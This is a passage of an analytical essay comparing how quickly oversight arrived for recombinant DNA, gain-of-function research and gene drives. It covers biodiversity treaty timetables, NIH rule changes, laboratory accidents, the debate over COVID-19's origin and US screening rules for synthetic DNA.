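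Members had also invited users of the guidance to report on their experience. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Submissions of information on experiences and assessment of applicability* (2026), the secretariat's call for these reports, was issued on 14 April 2026, more than 17 months after the decision, and set a deadline of 22 May. Users cannot have had much to report, because without any releases they could have tried the guidance only on proposals, training exercises or confined work. Asking for evidence before a revision is sensible, but the useful evidence may not exist until somebody runs a field trial.

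### The shortest time a new rule can take

Treaty members meet about every two years, and because they never agreed on a voting rule for matters of substance, they decide by consensus. If a new rule needs *n* meetings, the time from its first meeting to its last is at least

24 × (*n* − 1) months

New guidance normally needs three meetings, held 24 months apart. Members ask for topics at the first, commission a text at the second, and accept it at the third. The process therefore takes at least 48 months, even if nobody objects. A problem that appears just after a meeting must wait up to 24 months for the next one, which raises the total to 72. Every meeting that ends without agreement adds another 24 months.

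The gene drive guidance took 71 months from the 2018 meeting and 94 from the failed attempt in 2016. The pandemic added about two years by delaying the 2020 meeting until 2022. Without that delay, the guidance could have arrived close to the 48-month minimum, so the drafters were about as quick as the timetable allowed. If regulators can tolerate one doubling in a technology's capability before guidance arrives, a procedure with a four-year minimum suits only technologies that take at least four years to double.

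In principle, members of the protocol could make a binding rule faster by amending its annex on risk assessment. They must receive the proposed text six months before a meeting, and if they cannot reach consensus, they may adopt it by a two-thirds vote as a last resort. The amendment takes effect a year after members receive formal notice of its adoption, except in countries that object, so a well-timed proposal could take about 18 months. Tsioumani and Rabitz mention this option as an alternative to voluntary guidance, but members have not used it for gene drives, so the slow pace comes partly from their choice of procedure.

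### Horizon scanning and the meeting in Yerevan

Horizon scanning, a regular and organised search for developments that may need new rules, was meant to shorten the time before the first meeting. The convention's members agreed in 2018 that they needed it. In 2022 they set up a process, supported by an expert group until the next meeting. The group identified five priorities, including gene drives for altering wild species on a large scale, self-spreading vaccines for wildlife, and the combination of synthetic biology with artificial intelligence.

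In 2024 members only "noted" this work. Their decision did not mention the five priorities, and they turned to a plan to help countries build expertise in synthetic biology. Tsioumani and Rabitz write that the meeting "gutted" the process. In 2026 a later expert group produced another list of five priorities. The list did not include gene drives by name, though some would fall under its heading for conservation uses.

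Governments were still divided in August 2026, when the scientific advisory body of the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Nairobi to prepare the next decision. Its draft, *Synthetic biology* (2026), uses square brackets to mark wording that countries had not agreed on. The bracketed text included a proposal for a new expert group, an alternative paragraph calling such a group unnecessary, and recognition of the value of horizon scanning. It also included an admission that the convention had no clear way to identify the newest developments and assess their effects.

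Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026), in *CBD*, an article for the campaign group Third World Network, list countries' positions on a new expert group. Egypt, South Africa and Tanzania spoke in favour of the group, and the European Union, Japan, Mexico and others supported one in writing. Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe opposed it. Panama argued that it was not a responsible use of resources, and Argentina did not want new obligations. Australia and New Zealand had also proposed in writing to end the process. Sirinathsinghji and Lim favour more oversight and dismiss some claims about the benefits of synthetic biology as hype, but their list of positions is specific enough to be useful.

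The draft on risk assessment offered a similar choice. In October 2025 the Convention on Biological Diversity's advisers left open whether to create a new expert group or provide more training based on existing guidance.

Members adopted decisions on both subjects in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists the two decisions but not which of the bracketed options members adopted. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), a long analysis of the conference, reports that countries signed off on all the major texts, but money dominated the talks and neither subject has a heading among the analysis's key outcomes. Members' next chance to commission or accept guidance is in Quito in 2028, whatever they decided about new expert groups.

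Under a less disputed part of the synthetic biology draft, the secretariat would review all the convention's work on the subject since 2010 and submit the results before the nineteenth meeting of the members. The Quito meeting is the eighteenth, so on the usual timetable governments would discuss the review in about 2030, 15 years after the first CRISPR drives in insects.

### Is the treaty becoming weaker?

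Tsioumani and Rabitz compared the convention's recent decisions with its earlier record. Its members concluded three binding protocols on biotechnology between 2000 and 2010, but in 2022 and 2024 they produced voluntary and often vague texts on genetic data, risk assessment and synthetic biology. The researchers judge these texts by how far they bind governments, how precisely they state a duty, and whether an outside body can interpret or apply them. They call the decline on these criteria "de-legalization" and warn that it lets the convention gradually become irrelevant as technology changes.

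Their clearest example of vagueness is a 2024 decision on genetic data. Members decided that companies profiting from such data should pay into a fund, but they set only indicative rates and merely invited governments to encourage payment. The researchers doubted that such a loose text would work. Two years later, Carbon Brief described the fund as nearly empty.

Tsioumani and Rabitz consider a more hopeful explanation, that small voluntary steps often prepare the way for binding law. Voluntary guidelines from 2002 on sharing the benefits of genetic resources led to a binding protocol in 2010. They reject this explanation for the present period because they see governance steadily softening while the technology speeds up. The evidence supports them better on horizon scanning than on gene drives. Members largely abandoned a horizon-scanning process they had just created, but on gene drives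 they went from having no specific guidance in 2016 to having a technical text by 2024. That text is weaker than the protocols of the 2000s, but it adds to the Cartagena Protocol's general rules on risk and doesn't replace anything stronger.

The researchers think shifting national interests are the main cause. In the 1990s most developing countries had little biotechnology industry and feared the risks of imported crops, and the European Union wanted strict international rules to match its own. Brazil has since become a major producer and appears to want the convention to stop regulating biotechnology. China and India now have large biotechnology industries, the EU has considered deregulating some gene-edited crops, and several African countries see gene drives as a possible way to fight disease. Environmental movements have also shifted much of their attention to climate change.

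This account explains why the coalition for strict rules shrank, though it may understate how much of it remains. Tsioumani and Rabitz wrote that only a handful of civil society organisations were still pressing the convention for precautionary regulation. In Nairobi, however, Sirinathsinghji and Lim heard India, Egypt, Russia and Costa Rica call for a precautionary approach. The texts could be weak even if interests had not shifted everywhere, because under consensus a few determined opponents can block a stronger one.

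### Would case-by-case assessment be enough?

Many researchers and several governments do not regard the softer texts as a failure. They argue that regulators should judge each organism separately, on evidence about its design, its species and the place of release. O'Loughlin reports in *CBD SBSTTA-28* that delegates in Nairobi repeatedly defended such assessments. She works for Target Malaria, a research consortium that hopes to use gene drives against mosquitoes. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, a coalition that supports the research, called the new guidance and the focus on training "a turning point" in its *Outcome Statement* (2024).

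There is a good case for this approach. A drive that fades after a few generations poses a different risk from one that could spread across a continent, and the risks also differ between mosquitoes and rats on an island. A single rule would probably be too strict for some drives and too lax for others. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, so a general moratorium could lead to many preventable deaths if gene drives turned out to work.

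Case-by-case assessment still requires a method, and the treaty offers guidance specific to gene drives only for mosquitoes. It also requires somebody with authority over everyone the release may affect. Third World Network argues that gene drives will almost inevitably spread across borders, which strains the protocol's consent procedure. That procedure was designed for deliberate shipments, such as a cargo of modified seed. If an organism crosses a border unintentionally, the country it came from must notify and consult the countries it may affect, but they have no veto. Lawyers could dispute whether a crossing is unintentional when the scientists expected it. A careful national assessment would not settle that dispute, so on this point the critics are right that governments need more than case-by-case review.

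### The votes at IUCN and the halt in Burkina Faso

Conservationists have also debated gene drives in the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and private organisations. In 2016, members asked IUCN to study gene drives and to withhold support for the research until it had done so. In October 2025, at a congress in Abu Dhabi, members narrowly rejected a moratorium on the genetic engineering of wild species and adopted a policy on synthetic biology. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Outcome Statement* (2025) welcomed the policy's case-by-case approach and acknowledged that it was "not a blanket endorsement". IUCN decides by vote, but it holds a congress only about every four years. The policy, which does not bind governments, took 109 months from the 2016 request.

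Burkina Faso's government acted much faster. Target Malaria, which Burt helped to establish, had spent years preparing communities there for trials, and planned to test simpler modified mosquitoes before any with a gene drive. It released a first, sterile strain in 2019. On 11 August 2025, with the national biosafety agency's approval, it released a second strain whose offspring were mostly male. Neither strain carried a gene drive. A week later the authorities suspended the work, and on 22 August the government ended the project and ordered its mosquitoes destroyed.

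Officials ordered a complete halt 11 days after a release of modified mosquitoes. The decision came in time because those mosquitoes would die out without further releases. If they had carried a gene drive designed to spread, closing the laboratory just as quickly would not have stopped the insects already outside.

The halt also shows how much a phased approach depends on political consent. Target Malaria had its permits and years of preparation, but a military government could withdraw its support at once. The consortium also has a research team in neighbouring Ghana. If Ghana approved a gene drive release, mosquitoes could carry the drive across the border into Burkina Faso, even though Burkina Faso had expelled the project.

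## Why did the three cases move at different speeds?

The wait between a public warning and the first rule with consequences was about three years for recombinant DNA, eleven for gain-of-function research and ten for gene drives.

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Gene drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public warning | June 1973, vote for a public letter | February 2001, mousepox paper | July 2014, though Burt urged care in 2003 |
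| First norm | July 1974, call for a moratorium | January 2012, flu researchers' moratorium | July 2015, agreed laboratory safeguards |
| First rule with consequences | June 1976, NIH guidelines | March 2012, federal policy | April 2024, NIH laboratory requirements |
| Months from warning to rule | 36 | 133 | 117 |
| Typical interval between revisions | 30 months to the first, then about 3 | 43 months on average | No revision yet; treaty meetings about every 24 months |
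| Who could amend the rules | NIH director, after public notice and committee advice | White House and the departments that fund research | Treaty members by consensus; NIH for laboratories it funds |
| Speed of the capability | One demonstration in 1973, thousands of laboratories by 1983 | Alarming results in 2001 and 2011, no steady rate | Proposal in 2003, CRISPR insect drive in 2015, no known release |

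Recombinant DNA spread through laboratories very quickly and still got its rules first, so the speed of a technology cannot fully explain slow oversight.

The 117 months for gene drives make oversight look slower than it was, because university committees were already reviewing the experiments under the older NIH Guidelines. The 133 months for gain-of-function research may make oversight look faster than it was. That count ends with the March 2012 policy, which made agencies look for risky projects, but the government did not pause funding until October 2014, 164 months after the mousepox paper.

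### Few researchers and a dominant funder

Small groups of researchers agreed on voluntary limits quickly. Flu researchers stopped work four months after the H5N1 announcement, and gene drive researchers agreed on safeguards four months after the fruit fly paper. Recombinant DNA biologists agreed on limits 16 months after the first demonstration in bacteria.

The number of laboratories involved does not explain how long each case waited for an official rule. Gain-of-function work on flu involved few laboratories, yet it waited far longer than recombinant DNA, which thousands of laboratories soon took up. Numbers may matter more in future, because a moratorium among colleagues has little influence on people outside the profession. Harris (2019), in *Dual Use Threats*, describes how modified organisms have become quicker and cheaper to make in many countries, including at companies and in some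 amateur laboratories.

Having a dominant funder more clearly sped up oversight of recombinant DNA. NIH paid for most of the research and could impose conditions without waiting for Congress. But NIH also paid for both H5N1 studies, and it could have attached conditions to such grants at any time after 2001. Yet once the president ordered action, NIH took only two days to stop considering new grants for dangerous gain-of-function research, in May 2025. Controlling the money shortens the implementation lag, but it does much less to help officials notice a problem or agree on what to do.

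It also covers only what the funder pays for and chooses to include. Evans and Palmer (2017), in *Anomaly handling and the politics of gene drives*, point out that gene drives fell outside the American dual-use policies of 2012 and 2014. Gene drive research had several funders with different aims. When the National Academies began their study in 2015, NIH spoke of supporting the best science, and the Gates Foundation spoke of persistent problems such as malaria. DARPA, the US military's research agency, warned that there might be no time to wait for communities to deliberate. Members of the study committee objected that their instructions treated some development of gene drives as inevitable. No single funder could set terms for this field as NIH had in 1976, and none could consent on behalf of a country next to a release site.

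Even a strong funder depends on universities to apply its terms. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), a white paper based on surveys, interviews and workshops, calls American biosafety policy among the most sophisticated in the world. But it finds that implementation is fragmented and depends heavily on each institution's resources.

### Who had to agree to a change

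Revisions came further apart when more parties had to agree. After 1978 one NIH official could change the recombinant DNA rules, and changes came about every three months. Gain-of-function policy needed agreement between the White House and several agencies, and major changes came 43 months apart on average. Under the biodiversity treaty, new guidance takes at least 48 months even if no country objects.

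Gene drives allow a comparison within one technology. NIH added its laboratory requirements eight months after proposing them, while the treaty's guidance took 71 months from the 2018 meeting. The treaty had the harder subject, releases into the wild, but the gap is so wide that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

An official's power to act quickly helps little if nobody proposes anything. NIH proposed those requirements about eight years after researchers had agreed on their own safeguards. Officials also need a procedure for changing the rules. The NIH director had authority over the guidelines from 1976, but the rules did not change until the first revision, which created a routine for amending them.

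When rules are easy to amend, protections are also easy to remove. Hammond (2020), in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, complains that NIH abolished the country's highest level of review for genetic engineering experiments in changes "little noticed outside of US scientific circles". He was writing for Third World Network, which campaigns for stricter controls, but NIH did abolish the committee without a vote in Congress. One signature ended the 2024 gain-of-function policy, also without a vote in Congress, the day before it was due to take effect.

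States can also sometimes agree quickly. Within a year of the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, governments adopted two international agreements, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected (Rabitz, 2025, *A theory of international technology regulation*). Nuclear safety already had an international agency and several treaties, which must have helped. But the main difference from gene drives is probably that a disaster had happened and governments did not want to wait. The four-year minimum for gene drive guidance comes from the treaty's usual calendar, and governments could depart from it if they cared enough.

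### Cheap evidence and rare accidents

NIH could relax its recombinant DNA rules because evidence about the danger was fairly easy to get. A test on mice that went badly would only infect some mice, and because most of the work used *E. coli* K-12, results for that one strain applied to a large share of all experiments.

Ordinary research added to this evidence at no extra cost. Suppose that each experiment has the same chance *p* of causing visible harm. The chance that *n* experiments in a row cause none is

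(1 − *p*)^*n*

If each experiment has a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* experiments falls to about 5 per cent when *n* reaches 3/*p*. So after *n* harmless experiments, a harm rate much above 3/*n* is hard to believe. By 1983 laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without a demonstrated hazard. Even one million would make a rate above three in a million implausible. The calculation is only a guide, because real experiments differ and a slow or mild illness might escape notice. Still, the safety record improved every month without anyone having to organise a study.

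The same formula shows why gain-of-function research produced nothing comparable. The feared event is an escape that starts a pandemic, and the natural unit is a laboratory-year, meaning one year of work in one laboratory. Showing that a rate of one such escape per 10,000 laboratory-years is implausible would take 30,000 laboratory-years without one. If 40 laboratories do this work, that is 750 calendar years.

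Rates that low still matter because the harm could be large. If a pandemic would kill a million people, a rate of one in 10,000 means 100 expected deaths per laboratory-year, and a rate of one in a million means one. Over 25 years, or 1,000 laboratory-years, the chance that the 40 laboratories cause no pandemic is about 90 per cent at the higher rate and 99.9 per cent at the lower one. A virologist who believes the lower rate and a critic who believes the higher one can therefore both see a clean record and find no reason to change their minds.

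Researchers can study the steps that lead to a laboratory escape, such as failed equipment or an infected worker, and combine them in a model, but they can't test the risk directly by releasing a dangerous virus. Gryphon Scientific tried this kind of modeling in its risk assessment and found the data on human error too poor. That gap is partly a choice, since laboratories could record small accidents in a common format and pool the results. Better records would narrow the dispute, but researchers would still need a model to estimate how one infected worker could lead to an epidemic. That step differs for each virus, so a reassuring study of one modified flu strain provides little evidence about another.

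Gene drives pose another obstacle because regulators usually test a modified organism in stages, with less containment each time. Rabitz (2023), in *Biotechnology*, argues that this cannot work for gene drives, because even a small release would probably spread widely, so a field trial might become the full release. He adds that assessors cannot say in advance which environment the organism will enter, and that wild populations vary too much genetically to provide the usual unmodified comparison.

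The National Academies had recommended phased testing, and drives designed to fade out could supply the missing stage. Rabitz accepts that safeguards might permit controlled releases, but he suspects that the danger comes more from the purpose of gene drives, rapid large-scale change, than from their technical design. That seems too pessimistic about drives that fade out, since researchers could test one on an isolated population and learn from the results. But they would learn much less from such a trial about a drive meant to cross a continent.

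Good evidence that a technology is safe does not loosen rules by itself. *Risk appropriate science based innovation regulations*, an article that argues against precautionary rules for genetically modified crops, says that regulatory requirements are still increasing after 50 years of research on safety. Its view of the evidence is partisan, but if it is right about the trend, regulators can have decades of safety data and still add requirements. At NIH, the evidence reached an official who could act on it, and scientists who wanted lighter rules kept pressing him to do so.

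### Missing knowledge or opposed interests?

The biologists at Asilomar disagreed about details, but nearly all of them wanted the research to continue and had reason to accept some restrictions so that it could. People who wanted a wider public debate had no vote. In the gain-of-function dispute, the two sides disagree about whether some of the experiments should happen. Governments are similarly divided over gene drives, though Rabitz notes that they don't follow the usual split between rich and poor countries. Some European governments have been open to a moratorium, several developing countries have been more accommodating of the technology, and Australia and New Zealand have invasive species they would like to control.

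The effect of opposed interests depended on whether one side could act without the other's consent. American administrations could, so they rewrote the gain-of-function rules repeatedly, while treaty members needed their opponents' agreement and settled for voluntary texts.

Rabitz (2019), in *Institutional Drift in International Biotechnology Regulation*, tested the role of interests more systematically. He compared biosafety, biosecurity and the use of genetic resources to find out why international institutions had largely failed to adapt to genome editing, synthetic biology and the use of digital genetic data. In each area, he considered interests, knowledge and the institutions' own characteristics as possible causes. Knowledge explained the most, interests somewhat less, and the institutions' characteristics only a little. He concluded that larger and more centralised scientific assessments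 would help institutions adapt.

He found that institutional factors played a small role, which seems to contradict the pattern in the revision intervals. But he was comparing international institutions with each other, and all of them need states to agree before anything changes. Because this procedure varies little between them, it cannot explain much of the difference in their results. The difference in procedure between one NIH official and a treaty with 196 members is far larger.

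His later work gives more weight to interests but keeps knowledge as part of the explanation. His study with Tsioumani named shifting national interests as the main reason for the biodiversity treaty's softer decisions. In *A preliminary framework for understanding the governance of novel environmental technologies*, Rabitz, Feist and colleagues (2022) argue that when nobody can tell whether a technology is mainly a threat or a remedy, existing rules give no clear answer and institutions drift. They add that governments that like the status quo may use this uncertainty as an excuse to wait. In his 2025 theory, uncertainty and the unequal spread of technical capacity both weaken early international rules. By the time these obstacles shrink, industries and institutions have grown around the technology, and governments mostly build on the rules they already have.

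Recombinant DNA fits the 2019 account best, because NIH changed its rules as new knowledge became available, although NIH is a national body and Rabitz was writing about international ones. Gene drives fit the later account better. In 2024 treaty members only "noted" their own experts' work, did not mention the priorities it had identified, and largely abandoned the process behind it. A lack of knowledge cannot explain why governments turned away from a source of it, and they might have done the same with a bigger scientific assessment.

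Gain-of-function research is harder to classify. Officials had a list of worrying experiments and a draft remedy years before the 2012 policy, and inattention explains that delay better than ignorance or open conflict does. The 2022 framework describes the dispute after 2012 fairly well, because uncertainty about accidents let each side keep its position. But calling that uncertainty a "pretext" would be unfair to many of the scientists involved, who read thin evidence differently.

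Knowledge can also mean a shared understanding of what the rules cover, which Rabitz includes in his 2023 work. The three cases differ fairly clearly on this. Anyone could tell whether an experiment joined DNA from different organisms, and NIH kept its definition unchanged from 1976 to at least 1990. American officials have redefined risky gain-of-function research several times. Treaty members long discussed gene drives as part of "synthetic biology", which has no agreed definition, and the term "gene drive" itself covers mechanisms that work in very different ways. NIH's definition was easy to apply, but it turned out to be a poor guide to which experiments were dangerous.

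A new technology also gets rules sooner when existing rules fit it. Rabitz (2023), in *Conclusions and Outlook*, finds that most international responses to new technologies are deficient, with exceptions mainly where existing rules can easily cover the new technology. The Cartagena Protocol fits gene drives less easily because it was designed for trade, with a known exporter and importer. In Rabitz's example, gene drive mosquitoes released in Burkina Faso would very probably affect Ghana, Togo, Benin and the Ivory Coast, and might eventually reach Cameroon. The protocol does not specify how likely the mosquitoes must be to reach a country before that country's consent is required.

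Evans and Palmer would object to treating this fit as a plain fact. In their account, some people argue that gene drives already exist in nature, or that wild insects will evolve resistance, and that regulators therefore need nothing new. Others present gene drives as proof that the whole system is failing. Each side describes the technology in a way that suits the rules it wants. If Evans and Palmer are right, knowledge and interests are hard to separate even in principle, because interests affect what people accept as knowledge.

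### The limits of three famous cases

Recombinant DNA had almost every advantage: a dominant funder, one official who could change the rules, a danger that researchers could test and a profession that mostly wanted the same outcome. Gene drives had almost none of these. Any one of these differences might have produced most of the gap in speed, and the table would look the same whichever one did. Three cases are too few to work out statistically how much each of the five explanations contributed. The cases also come from different periods, and American agencies faced fewer demands for analysis in 1976 than they do now, which might account for part of NIH's early speed.

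Comparisons within a case are more informative because fewer things change. NIH's power over grants and the technique itself were the same before and after the 1978 revision, but amendments became far more frequent once a procedure existed. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the experts at Falmouth had reported on *E. coli* K-12 in 1977, so NIH gained better evidence and a better procedure at nearly the same time.

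The three cases are also famous, which makes them a poor sample. Historians and lawyers write much more about technologies that caused a public argument or became a model for later ones than about techniques that got adequate rules without fuss or never got any. Rabitz (2023), in *Technology and International Institutions*, warns that leaving out "negative" cases, where institutions did not respond, would bias the theory built on the rest. His examples include de-extinction, the attempt to recreate extinct species, which had drawn no international response by 2023. A fairer test would list every major new technique in biology from a given decade before checking how its oversight turned out, then record the same dates for each, leaving a blank where no rule was made.

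## What harm came from slow oversight, and what from hasty oversight?

How long a rule took matters only if somebody came to harm during the wait, or lost something because the rule arrived too soon. It is easy to blame delay for any accident that happened before a rule did, so the accusation needs a test. Delay is to blame if three conditions hold:

- harm occurred
- a rule that would have prevented it was feasible at the time
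- that rule was missing or out of date

When somebody breaks a sound rule, the fault lies in enforcement, and officials could not have prevented the harm by writing rules faster. Martin Cline's unauthorised gene transfer in 1980 was such a case. According to Fredrickson's memoir, an NIH committee found that Cline had violated both the recombinant DNA guidelines and the federal regulations that protect people in medical research.

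### Accidents in laboratories and clinics

In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus that had stopped circulating in people twenty years earlier began to spread again, first in northern China and then in the Soviet Union. Flu viruses normally change every year, but this one closely matched strains from about 1950, so it had almost certainly been kept frozen in the meantime. Most of those who fell ill were under about 25 and had never been exposed to it. The pandemic was mild, though a common estimate is that it killed 700,000 people.

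Virologists still don't know how the virus got out. Some suspect a laboratory accident, while others think a vaccine trial is more likely because a 1976 flu scare in the United States had made H1N1 vaccines a priority. Either way, a preventive rule was feasible, since laboratories already graded microbes by danger and could have treated an extinct human flu strain as a serious hazard without new equipment. No such rule appears to have applied to the laboratories involved. Even in the United States, the 1976 NIH guidelines would not have covered the virus, because nobody had altered its genes. Delay probably deserves much of the blame, though few people had recognised the danger before the virus escaped.

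US biosafety guidance was slow to reflect the danger of flu strains that no longer circulated. In 2005, American test kits containing H2N2, the strain behind the 1957 pandemic, went to more than 3,700 laboratories. The strain had not circulated since 1968, so most people under 37 had no immunity to it, yet the guidance still allowed laboratories to handle it at biosafety level 2. Nobody is known to have caught the virus, and officials then raised the required level.

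The SARS laboratory infections came after the 2003 epidemic had ended. A student in Singapore caught the virus that September, a scientist in Taiwan caught it in December, and two researchers in Beijing fell ill in early 2004. The Singapore and Taiwan patients infected nobody else. The Beijing outbreak infected nine people and killed one, the mother of one of the researchers.

The World Health Organization had already advised laboratories to grow the virus only at biosafety level 3. The Taiwanese scientist, who worked at level 4, broke the rules by cleaning up a spill without proper precautions and became infected. In Singapore, the virus had contaminated the student's samples of another virus, in a laboratory that outside investigators criticised for poor standards. The Beijing researchers had worked in an ordinary laboratory with virus that their institute believed was dead, but nobody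 had adequately checked that the treatment had killed it. Both broken rules and gaps in the rules contributed to the death in Beijing. China issued a national regulation on laboratory biosafety in November 2004 and Singapore passed a law in 2005, so both governments evidently thought their earlier rules were too weak.

American laboratories repeatedly mistook live pathogens for dead ones, as had happened in Beijing. In June 2004, researchers in Oakland, California, found that supposedly dead anthrax from a supplier was alive. In June 2014, a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta passed live anthrax to colleagues who thought it was dead and had not protected themselves, possibly exposing about 75 employees. A year later, the US Army's Dugway laboratory in Utah turned out to have sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories over about a decade.

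Federal regulations on dangerous microbes existed throughout, but they did not require a laboratory to prove that its method of killing the microbes worked. The government did not add this simple requirement until January 2017, 151 months after the Oakland warning and 31 months after the Atlanta incident. Nobody fell ill in any of these episodes, so there is no harm to blame on the delay, but there easily could have been.

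The other famous incident of 2014 was a failure to enforce a clear rule. That July, staff clearing a storeroom on NIH's campus found six vials of smallpox from the 1950s, two of which held live virus. Since the 1980s only two laboratories in the world, one American and one Russian, had been allowed to keep smallpox, but nobody had checked the storeroom.

Jesse Gelsinger's death is a mixed case, but mostly involved broken rules. He was 18 and had a liver disorder that he controlled with diet and drugs when he joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. He died four days after researchers infused a modified virus into his liver. FDA investigators reported that the team had not promptly disclosed serious side effects in earlier participants, and that his blood ammonia was above the trial's limit when he received the virus. The university and the researchers later settled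 with the government without admitting wrongdoing.

After his death, NIH asked other teams using the same type of virus for their records. It learned of 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which researchers had reported promptly, although the guidelines required it. Many of those patients were already very ill, so the treatment may not have caused the events. But with only about 6 per cent of events reported promptly, anyone would have struggled to see a pattern. NIH had written the right rule years before but had not noticed how few researchers followed it.

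Oversight had also weakened during the trial. NIH's advisory committee, the RAC, had worried about infusing the virus directly into the liver, and the researchers agreed to use another route. According to a 1999 article in the New York Times Magazine, the FDA later had them change back, and nobody told the RAC, which NIH was then reorganising. It is unclear whether the other route would have saved Gelsinger. If it would have, he died because a safeguard was carelessly removed, a mistake a faster rule-maker could make just as easily.

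| Event | Known harm | Rule at the time | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1, 1977 | Perhaps 700,000 deaths | None known for extinct human flu strains | Probably delay |
| SARS infections, 2003–04 | One death, 11 known infections | International advice, weaker national rules | Delay and breaches |
| Gelsinger trial, 1999 | One death | Duty to report serious side effects at once | Breaches |
| Anthrax, 2014 | None | Regulations that required no proof the bacteria were dead | Delay, without illness |
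| Smallpox vials, 2014 | None | Ban outside two laboratories | Enforcement |

Nearly all the deaths in the table come from the 1977 pandemic, the event whose cause is least certain. Without it, the accidents would be a much stronger argument for inspecting laboratories than for writing rules faster.

### What the origin of COVID-19 would imply

COVID-19 has killed at least seven million people, so its origin would matter more to this accounting of harm than everything else combined, but that origin is still disputed. Many virologists think the virus passed to people from wild animals sold at the Huanan market in Wuhan, where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped. Others suspect an accident connected with research in the city, which has a leading laboratory for bat coronaviruses. That accident could have involved a natural virus or one that scientists had altered.

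In June 2025 an expert group convened by the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence favoured a natural origin for Covid-19. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the information the group had requested. By early 2025 the FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA leaned towards a research-related accident, the last two with low confidence. Four other US agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards a natural origin, also with low confidence. The White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory origin as fact.

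A release of documents in June 2026 did not settle where COVID-19 came from. The first item in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Document Index* (2026) is a report that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote in May 2020. According to The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments*, the report concluded that the conditions for an accidental release of a modified virus had existed in Wuhan, and gave the laboratory and natural theories equal weight. This means an accident was possible, but it does not show that one happened, and the intelligence agencies remain divided.

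Each explanation points to a different set of rules:

| If the virus came from | Relevant rules | Was a feasible rule missing or out of date? |
|---|---|---|
| Animals on sale | Controls on the wildlife trade | Probably. China banned the trade in most wild land animals for food in February 2020, 17 years after SARS |
| A natural virus, through research | Precautions for fieldwork and laboratory containment | Possibly. The Wuhan institute did some coronavirus work at biosafety level 2 |
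| A virus altered in a laboratory | Gain-of-function rules | Possibly. American rules reached only work with American funding |

Regulators would still bear some blame if COVID-19 had a natural origin. The SARS outbreak showed in 2003 that a coronavirus could reach people through the wildlife trade, and China showed that a ban was feasible when it imposed one within weeks of the COVID-19 outbreak. Regulation would then have lagged by 17 years, in the wildlife trade rather than in laboratories.

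A laboratory origin for Covid-19 would not necessarily prove the critics of gain-of-function research right. If a researcher caught a natural virus from a bat or a sample, a ban on enhancing viruses would have made no difference, and the useful rule would have been stricter containment for unmodified viruses. The American definitions of gain-of-function research would matter only if the virus had been altered. Even then, a tighter definition could have stopped an American grant to Wuhan but not an experiment that the Chinese government paid for.

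Another delay is open to criticism wherever the virus came from. No international rule required laboratories that collect dangerous viruses to log their samples and accidents and show the records to outside investigators. Such a rule was technically feasible and might have settled the question of the virus's origin within months. Governments would have resisted it, China probably most of all.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

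The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) says that American biosecurity tools have not kept pace with technology. The screening of DNA orders is a good example, although nobody is known to have been harmed because of this gap. *The Biorisk Question*, an essay by the biotechnology company Asimov, explains that anyone who wanted the genes of a dangerous organism once had to get a physical sample, which laboratories usually guarded well. Now companies make DNA to order from a sequence that the customer sends as a file. Many suppliers therefore began to check orders voluntarily and refuse suspicious ones.

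The government's efforts to turn that habit into a rule have taken almost 18 years:

| Date | Step | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | Health department (HHS) publishes proposed guidance | – |
| October 2010 | Final guidance, voluntary | 11 |
| August 2020 | HHS asks the public about revising it | 118 |
| April 2022 | Draft revision | 20 |
| October 2023 | Revised guidance, still voluntary | 18 |
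| April 2024 | White House makes screened suppliers a condition of research funding | 6 |
| May 2025 | President orders a replacement within 90 days | 13 |
| November 2026 | White House issues the replacement | 18 |
| October 2027 | Replacement due in full force | 11 |

HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) dealt with one form of genetic material. The final version came out in 2010, and HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) replaced it exactly 13 years later. By then, biologists could readily convert one form into another and build long sequences from very short ones, and machines that print DNA on a laboratory bench had become common. The old guidance relied on lists of regulated organisms, while the new one asked suppliers to look as well for other sequences known to contribute to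 disease. It also recommended lowering the minimum length for screening from 200 units of DNA to 50 within three years. The 2010 text had become outdated because the technology changed, not because anyone had weakened it, and HHS let almost ten years pass before asking whether it needed revising.

HHS then spent 38 months on the revision. In contrast, developers needed about ten months to repair screening software that missed some AI-designed proteins, according to a 2025 study in *Science*. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) retested the repaired tools and found them effective.

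The 2024 framework finally made screening a condition of federal money for life sciences research, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. A year later, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, the order that also stopped the gain-of-function policy, gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They missed the deadline by 15 months, so suppliers and laboratories waited 18 months to learn what the new rules would be, even though the order was meant to produce better rules faster.

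The replacement is considerably stronger. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, describes its rules. Anyone who spends federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and check every order of 50 units or more, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that approved software has authorised. A researcher can lose their funding over a violation and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

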